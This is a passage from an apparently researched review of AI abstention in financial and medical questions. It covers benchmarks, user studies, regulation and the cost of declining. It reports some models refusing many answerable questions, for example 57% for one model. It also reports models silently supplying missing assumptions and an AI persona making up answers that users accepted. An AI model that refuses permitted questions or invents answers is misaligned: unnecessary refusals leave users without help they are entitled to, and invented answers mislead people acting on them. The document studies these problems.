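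The rises probably have other causes as well. The two sets of questions are not strictly matched pairs, and some of the "altered" questions look complete. One asks at what level pass-through taxation applies to a partnership, which has a textbook answer. Another asks which fact someone would need to calculate a Chinese consumption tax, so the missing information is the correct option. Questions like these may be easier than the originals.

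Some of the Chinese scores also look suspicious. GPT-OSS-120B got only 10.5% of the complete questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options with one right answer. Some questions require several letters, which makes guessing harder, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 79% on the same set. The software might have misread or mismarked the answers.

The "none of the above" version comes closer to testing abstention because it lets a model reject every specific answer. General-purpose models often failed to do this, especially in Chinese. In one English example, GPT-5.1-mini wrote "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer" and chose 20. Li and Gu found that models working on mathematics also noticed something was wrong but didn't act on it.

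A model can choose "none of the above" without noticing that anything is missing. It may assume the usual condition, work out the original answer and find that it isn't on the list. Also, for GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and the finance model DianJin-R1-32B, the scores with a condition missing are identical to the "none of the above" scores in both languages. The paper may have printed one set of results twice, in which case GPT-OSS-120B's rise to 89.1% would not show the effect of removing a condition alone.

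The models' explanations are better evidence. Dai and colleagues checked whether each explanation identified the missing condition.

| Model | Chose "none of the above", English | Identified the missing condition, English | Identified it, Chinese | Average stated confidence, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% | 41.1% | 94% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% | 5.7% | 94% |
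| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% | 1.1% | 96% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 93% |

These models usually rejected the listed answers but seldom explained what was missing. The smallest model explained it most often, which suggests that training matters more here than size. The explanation scores are probably too low, since a question that is actually complete has no missing condition to identify. They still suggest that when a financial question leaves out an assumption, these models tend to supply one without telling the user. The data do not show that missing conditions make models less accurate, or how often models would abstain if the prompt allowed it.

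A fairer test would let models reply that they need more information, but would give full credit only if they name the missing information. It would also offer this option on complete questions, to measure over-abstention.

Contradictory facts may be harder to handle than missing ones. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model worked through altered tax cases and could return either the tax owed or no answer. It abstained when facts were missing, but when the case contained a contradiction, it gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. When the same model was asked only to check the facts, it flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A tax chatbot could therefore run a separate check for contradictions before it calculates the tax.

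A smaller classifier could do part of that checking. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a finance question contains everything needed to answer it, with an F1 score of 0.94. It was built to filter training data, and many of the faulty questions referred to missing tables or documents. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels, so the score measures agreement with that model. Both models could overlook a missing fact that only a tax expert would know to ask for.

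### When the document is missing or wrong

Early tests on company filings focused on whether answers were correct. FinanceBench (2023) has more than 10,000 questions and answers based on public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. GPT-4-Turbo's results were mixed and varied with how the model was given the documents, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026).

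Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested abstention more directly with the FailSafeQA benchmark. They took 220 questions about annual reports and gave 24 models either the wrong report or none at all, as if an upload had failed. In these cases, the model should decline and explain the problem. They also gave models the right report but misspelled the question, shortened it, put it in a layperson's words or added scanning errors to the report. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave a good answer to the original question and all of these variations.

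| Model | Declined, wrong report | Declined, no report | Good answers to every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 95% | 66% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 68% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 67% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 43% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 54% | 24% | 86% |

o3-mini, the model that answered most reliably, failed to decline properly in 41% of the cases where it should have. The two Qwen-based models answered about equally well, but the one that DeepSeek had trained to reason declined about half as often. This is consistent with AbstentionBench, which reported that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining.

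The task also affected how often o3-mini declined: 27% of the time when asked to write something, such as a blog post, compared with 63% for ordinary questions. Kamble and colleagues suggest extracting the facts before writing the text, which would let a system stop before it starts writing.

These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, the company that makes the top-scoring Palmyra model. Another language model judged the replies. Ordinary software can easily catch a missing upload, but a wrong report is harder to catch in practice because the system has to compare the report with the question.

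*Show Your Work* (2026) tests models with 1,000 questions about recent filings from 45 large US companies. For 125 of the questions, the right answer is "not found". Each question comes with three pages, and the model must return the figure, the page and a quotation that software can check. A right number without valid evidence scores zero, which discourages answering from memory. The test scores accuracy on the 875 answerable questions separately from abstention on the other 125. Writing sound questions was difficult. In three early rounds of checks on samples of 100 questions, 87, 76 and 96 passed, and the failures came from the wording.

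In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer customers' questions from a bank's documents. To teach the model to abstain, they included 17,795 examples whose documents were on topic but did not contain the answer, with "I don't know" as the target reply. The fine-tuned model abstained on 12.0% of 258 questions from three institutions, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma and 20.2% for GPT-4.1.

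Katerenchuk and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's rate as excessive. But they do not report how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, so the rates alone can't show which model judged best. A comparison of training methods gives more detail:

| Training data | Abstained | Share of abstentions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data only | 0.4% | 0% |
| Banks' own data only | 17.4% | 53% |
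| Both, mixed together | 46.5% | 39% |
| Outside data first, then the banks' data | 13.2% | 56% |

The last method worked best, but 13.2% of 258 questions is about 34 abstentions, and some 15 of those were on questions the documents did answer. The mix of examples needed tuning as well. The researchers tried making between 10% and 30% of the training examples unanswerable and settled on 22%, because above 26% the model withheld many more answers it could have given. (Their published counts work out at 18%, so another bank should not copy the figure without testing it.)

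At a large US credit union, the new model resolved 84.5% of customers' queries, up from 77.4% with the previous one. This is encouraging, but some resolved queries may have been answered wrongly, since a customer who believes a wrong answer about a fee may have no reason to ask for a person.

### Chatbots as personal advisers

Asking for a client's circumstances helps only if the model uses the answers. Ross and Lo gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked each model to build portfolios from 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to find which client details best predicted the recommendations. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. GPT-5.4 used the details more evenly. Letting models search the web reduced the reliance on risk tolerance in some cases, but it made three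 of the four recommend more similar portfolios to different clients.

So the 35-year-old might still get bad advice from a model that asks a full set of questions. The model could learn about the house deposit and the card debt, then recommend mostly stocks because the user said a 30% fall would be acceptable.

People are also inconsistent about how much risk they will take. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked 3,712 US households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points.

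Some of those households had presumably changed their minds, so the advice they receive should change too. Bakshi and colleagues therefore tested whether a clarifying question could distinguish mistakes from real changes. They showed the models the earlier answers of 200 households, each with a new answer one step away on the four-step scale. When asked, the scripted client replied either that the new answer was a mistake or that the change was deliberate.

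| Approach | Change in stock share after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warn the model that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made models give less weight to both mistakes and real changes. In the main set of households, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. Asking the client worked much better, but the conditions were ideal because the researchers supplied the question and the client's reply was always clear. The test does not show that a chatbot would notice the discrepancy and ask about it without help.

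If a chatbot doesn't ask about a user's circumstances, its advice depends on what the user happens to mention. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that models' advice broadly agrees with economic theory about saving over a lifetime, but varies with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, partly because of what they ask. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) examined what kind of investor each model assumes by default. Adding a user's age, wealth or experience shifted every model's assumptions, but by different amounts.

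Neither Ross and Lo nor Bakshi and colleagues measured abstention, because both studies required models to recommend a portfolio. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) has a more suitable design, in which a model interviews a person playing an assigned investor, then discusses whether particular companies suit that investor. To test abstention, researchers could have some of these people leave out a debt or a deadline, then record whether the model asks about it before recommending anything.

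### The missing test of transfer

No published study appears to have trained or tuned abstention on general questions and then tested it, unchanged, on financial ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) examines whether improvements hold on a different dataset, but both of its datasets contain general knowledge questions. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained their model on banking data and tested it on banking questions.

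FailSafeQA offers indirect evidence that some ability to abstain carries over to finance, because most of the models it tested were general-purpose and still declined to answer some of the time. But without a matching test on general documents, the results don't show how much of that ability the models lost on financial ones.

The questions in *Show Your Work* would suit a direct test of whether an abstention threshold set on general questions with supplied passages also works on financial questions. The test would cover only facts found in documents. Personal recommendations would need a separate test, because the model has to work out which facts to ask for.

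### When the rules require a system to decline

Financial regulation can require a system to decline even when the model is confident. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), made rules for a new service called targeted support in its *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026). The service lets authorised firms make suggestions to predefined groups of consumers (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA update on advice guidance boundary review*, 2026). It began on 6 April 2026 and covers pensions and investments. Penningtons' *Rethinking investor engagement* places it between full personal advice and services that only carry out a customer's orders.

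Under targeted support, a firm judges whether a suggestion suits a group of customers, without fully assessing each one. But it must not make the suggestion to a customer if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it may be unsuitable for them. CMS's *Targeted support* gives information volunteered by the customer as an example of how a firm might know this.

Suppose a bank's chatbot suggests a stock fund to customers with large cash balances. If a 35-year-old in that group has mentioned credit card debt, the chatbot should not suggest the fund to them, even if it suits most of the group. The words "ought reasonably to know" probably also cover a debt that the customer mentioned earlier in the conversation and the model overlooked.

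Firms that give full personal advice have a stricter duty. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, they must not recommend an investment if they cannot obtain the information they need to assess suitability. A chatbot following the same rule would have to get answers to the questions in the worked example before giving advice. Bakshi and colleagues note that suitability rules also require advisers to check that a client's information is consistent, so a sudden change in stated risk tolerance is a reason to ask again.

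These duties apply to regulated firms, and general-purpose chatbots currently fall outside the FCA's remit. According to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, the regulator has given itself three to six months to decide whether to extend that remit. The rules for firms could also change. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules applications now open* reports that the FCA planned a consultation on simplifying its investment advice rules. For now, a bank's chatbot may have to withhold a recommendation that a general-purpose chatbot is free to give, even if both run on the same model.

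## Counting what abstention costs in helpfulness

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Model B, which is the same model with a confidence threshold, answers 700 and gets 665 right and 35 wrong. B's selective risk is 5% and A's is 15%, but the threshold has removed 185 right answers along with 115 wrong ones.

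Which version is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth one point, an error costs λ points and an abstention counts as zero, A scores 850 − 150λ and B scores 665 − 35λ. B does better when

$$115\lambda > 185$$

which means when λ is above about 1.6. For the 56-year-old who wants to withdraw $40,000, a right answer saves a $300 adviser's fee, while a wrong one leaves them $3,700 worse off than paying the fee would have. That makes λ about 12, so B is much better. If someone asks what an index fund is, an error may do little more harm than a right answer does good, and A could be the better choice.

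The dollar figures already include the cost of abstaining, because they compare each outcome with paying the adviser. A test that simply scores an abstention as zero leaves this cost out. If each abstention costs *s* points, B does better only when

$$115\lambda > 185 + 300s$$

| Cost of each abstention (*s*) | B is better if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 right answers |
| 0.1 | 1.9 right answers |
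| 0.5 | 2.9 right answers |
| 1 | 4.2 right answers |

B may also be abstaining more than it needs to. With a perfect confidence score, it could have reached the same 5% error rate with 106 abstentions, all of them on questions that A gets wrong.

### How tests price an abstention

Ordinary accuracy sets λ at zero, so it always favours A. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe a test that penalises errors. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law and three other areas. Models answer without a search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

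One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer, 24.8, earns one point, and an answer of 28.0 loses one. An abstention earns nothing, and neither does "25", which counts as partly correct. The net score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

so λ is 1. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. People can easily misread this figure. Model A has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 15% of its answers are wrong, because it never abstains when it doesn't know.

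Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the ranking gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on the test and 5% to the share of failures that are not hallucinations. The table shows all these measures for A and B, on the assumption that the ranking adds the weighted percentages.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
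|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 66.5% | A |
| Net score (λ = 1) | 70 | 63 | A |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 10% | B |
| Points towards the overall ranking, out of 15 | 8.5 | 11.1 | B |

A developer could therefore advertise either version as the better one on the same benchmark.

When the test appeared in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that omits questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

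These leading models reach their scores in very different ways. The published figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 imply roughly the following results:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Unanswered or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of fully right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones than the other model. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. If each abstention loses half a point, a wrong answer has to lose more than about 1.3 points for Carbon to score higher. Carbon would still be the better choice for most medical and financial questions.

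The newest OpenAI models lean towards answering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. When Astra does not know an answer, it is therefore more likely to give a wrong one than to decline or get it partly right. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra.

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. If that score also subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were right about half the time. That error rate is acceptable when λ is 1, but far too high for questions about children's doses.

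These rates don't predict how often a chatbot will abstain in ordinary use. The questions are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert, and a real product can often search the web when the model doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit such products, because it can pass questions to other tools. An abstention inside the system then adds a few seconds of searching, and the user may never see it.

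### What people do when a model hedges or declines

A wrong answer does most of its harm when somebody acts on it, so hedging could reduce that harm without withholding the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence from Kim and colleagues (2024) that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in a language model's answers and less likely to rely on them.

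*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Participants saw a geography question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In every language, they relied more on strongly worded openings than on weak or moderate ones.

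Participants never saw the answers themselves, so this experiment measures how people react to wording, not whether they make better decisions. A hedge helps only if the model attaches it to answers that are more likely to be wrong, which is difficult because many models have unreliable confidence scores. If every reply begins with "I'm not sure", users may ignore the phrase or distrust correct answers too.

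Nahar and colleagues compared right answers, wrong answers and refusals. They showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions and replies on subjects including health, law and finance. The system declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group. Some refusals gave a brief reason, such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information".

People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers fell in between, even though people rated them less accurate than right ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but the same reasons made no significant difference when the system declined four questions (1.4 with a reason, 1.2 without).

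Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than answers from a system that never declined. A developer therefore can't assume that users will notice a model's caution and trust it more.

The ratings probably overstate how much people would prefer a wrong answer in real life. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong. A parent who later learned that an answer had given double the right dose would presumably rate it lower. But many products, like this experiment, collect ratings before the user could find out that an answer was wrong. A model trained on such ratings would learn to guess, and a method like ExAUL, which adjusts its threshold using users' feedback, could set the threshold too low.

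### When a clinician sees that the system has abstained

Experts might cope better with an abstention because they can fall back on their own judgment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The AI was a predictive model, not a chatbot. It estimated whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. A patient could have any combination of the three, and each needed a different treatment.

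Every clinician first treated three patients without help and then six with the AI. For half of the clinicians, the system replaced every wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you", which was possible because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. They also made it withhold a few correct predictions, about 11% of the total withheld. The table gives results for the conditions on which the system would abstain.

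| | No AI | AI shows its mostly wrong predictions | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the system abstained instead of showing bad predictions, clinicians no longer gave the extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed about as many needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one.

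The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. For this illness, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

These results matter for rules like Mozannar and Sontag's, which compare the model's chance of being right with the expert's. Developers usually estimate the expert's accuracy from decisions made without AI, which would be 62% here. If the expert's accuracy after an abstention is actually 55%, the system will sometimes defer when it should have answered. Developers should measure how accurate experts are after seeing the abstention message, and try several wordings.

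### Who loses most

The same abstention can help one user and harm another, depending on where they go next. Suppose Model B declines 300 questions that Model A would answer, and A gets 185 of them (about 62%) right. B's users get more right answers only if their next source is right more often than A. If a pharmacist is right 97% of the time and a user's own guess 40% of the time, B's abstention helps users who ask a pharmacist and harms those who guess.

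| | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers everything | 850 | 150 |
| Model B, then a pharmacist | 956 | 44 |
| Model B, then the user's own guess | 785 | 215 |

B cuts errors by more than two thirds for people who can reach a pharmacist but raises them by more than 40% for those who can only guess. An average over both groups would hide this difference. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on people with good access to care will probably set the threshold too high for everyone else. Some of the people in the KFF survey who did not consult a professional after using AI for health advice may have been unable to.

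A chatbot should not guess freely for people without a doctor, because they have nobody to catch its mistakes. It can ask what help they have ("Can you reach a pharmacist tonight?").

Some users may cope worse with abstentions than others. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 percentage points of accuracy when the AI showed wrong predictions and regained 13 when it abstained. Physicians lost 10 points and regained only 2. Experience with clinical software also seemed to matter, since missed treatments rose by 13 points after abstentions among clinicians who had never used it, but by only 2 points among those who had.

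These comparisons are exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. The difference is still a reason to test abstention with people who are new to a product.

In Nahar and colleagues' study, members of the public who most disliked uncertainty rated systems that declined questions more negatively. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating right answers 0.72 points higher on the five-point accuracy scale, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerated uncertainty well. The users who complain most about abstentions may therefore be the ones a guess would mislead most easily.

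A model can also abstain more often for one group than another, as happened with the borrowers in Guan and colleagues' test. A medical chatbot might abstain more often on questions about rare diseases, or on questions from people who describe their symptoms in unfamiliar terms. Developers should therefore report coverage and over-abstention for each group, as well as error rates.

### Between an answer and silence

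Yang and Wu point out that earlier tests of medical abstention do not distinguish between the several actions a chatbot could take after abstaining.

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional answer | There is no penalty if the money is still in the last employer's 401(k) plan, but usually an extra 10% if it is in an individual retirement account | The user may not know which condition applies |
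| Clarifying question | How much does the child weigh, and what strength is the syrup? | The user may check the final answer less carefully |
| Partial answer | The withdrawal counts as income, but the chatbot can't say whether a penalty applies | The user may assume that the missing part doesn't matter |
| Range | A bond fund could gain or lose within stated limits over six months | The user may plan around the more convenient end |
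| Referral with its urgency | A child who is hard to wake needs emergency care now | The user may be unable to reach the service |

For the 56-year-old, the conditional answer is the best of these because it covers only two cases and the user can probably find out which applies. For a dose, a clarifying question works better because listing every combination of weight and strength would make mistakes more likely. A range suits an investment return but not a dose, since a parent told "5 to 10 ml" could give 10 ml when the correct dose is 5 ml.

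Asking questions has a drawback that earlier work on accuracy missed. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock to install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one reply for each of three decisions. One reply met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

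| | No clarifying questions | After two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Clarifying questions increased acceptance of correct and flawed replies by similar amounts. Acceptance of flawed replies rose from 39% to 52%. If the same rates held elsewhere, a chatbot's questions would have to remove more than a quarter of its errors for users to accept fewer wrong answers in total.

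That figure is probably too pessimistic. Replies given after the questions matched people's preferences, whereas the other group received options chosen at random, so some people in that group rejected a reply only because they disliked it. Participants pointed out the error in 30% of flawed replies, down from 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The results were clearer on the location of the error. Participants accepted 60% of flawed replies when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. A parent who has typed in a child's weight and the strength of the syrup may similarly assume that the chatbot has used both correctly. If the chatbot repeated both figures next to the dose, a mistake would at least be easier to see.

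Even modest alternatives to declining can change the comparison between A and B. Suppose B could give a useful partial or conditional answer to 100 of the 300 questions it declines, and each was worth half a right answer. B would gain 50 points, and it would beat A whenever an error counted for more than about 1.2 right answers, down from 1.6.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to give such replies. AA-Omniscience awards nothing for a partly correct answer and counts a request for more context as a question not attempted. The scoring in DeepWeb-Bench and the reward in Abstain-R1 are exceptions.

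### Too much abstention or too little

The best evidence that models abstain too often comes from HalluLens, a benchmark that Nahar and colleagues describe. On one of its sets of factual questions, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when it answered, but it refused 57% of the answerable questions. Training can cause the same problem. In Abstain-R1, adding unanswerable questions to training lowered accuracy on answerable ones by ten percentage points. The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also show that abstaining can do harm even when the withheld prediction was wrong.

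The argument that models abstain too little is based on newer models. Although the AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 still answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. It leaves at most 10% unanswered, so even if it knew the answers to all of those, its errors would outnumber its needless abstentions by two to one. Users can't be relied on to catch such errors. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

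On hard factual questions, abstaining too little seems to be a bigger problem for most leading models than abstaining too much. Llama-3.1-405B dates from 2024, so its refusals are weak evidence about current models.

Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to judge. It gets only 5% of the questions wrong but leaves up to 37% unanswered, and the scores do not show how many of those it would have got right. Artificial Analysis could find out by asking for a best guess after each abstention, much as Chen and colleagues did with their trained model. If 60% of Carbon's guesses were right, answering those questions would raise its net score at a penalty of 1 (λ = 1). At a penalty of 9, each of those answers would lose an average of three points, so abstaining would score better.
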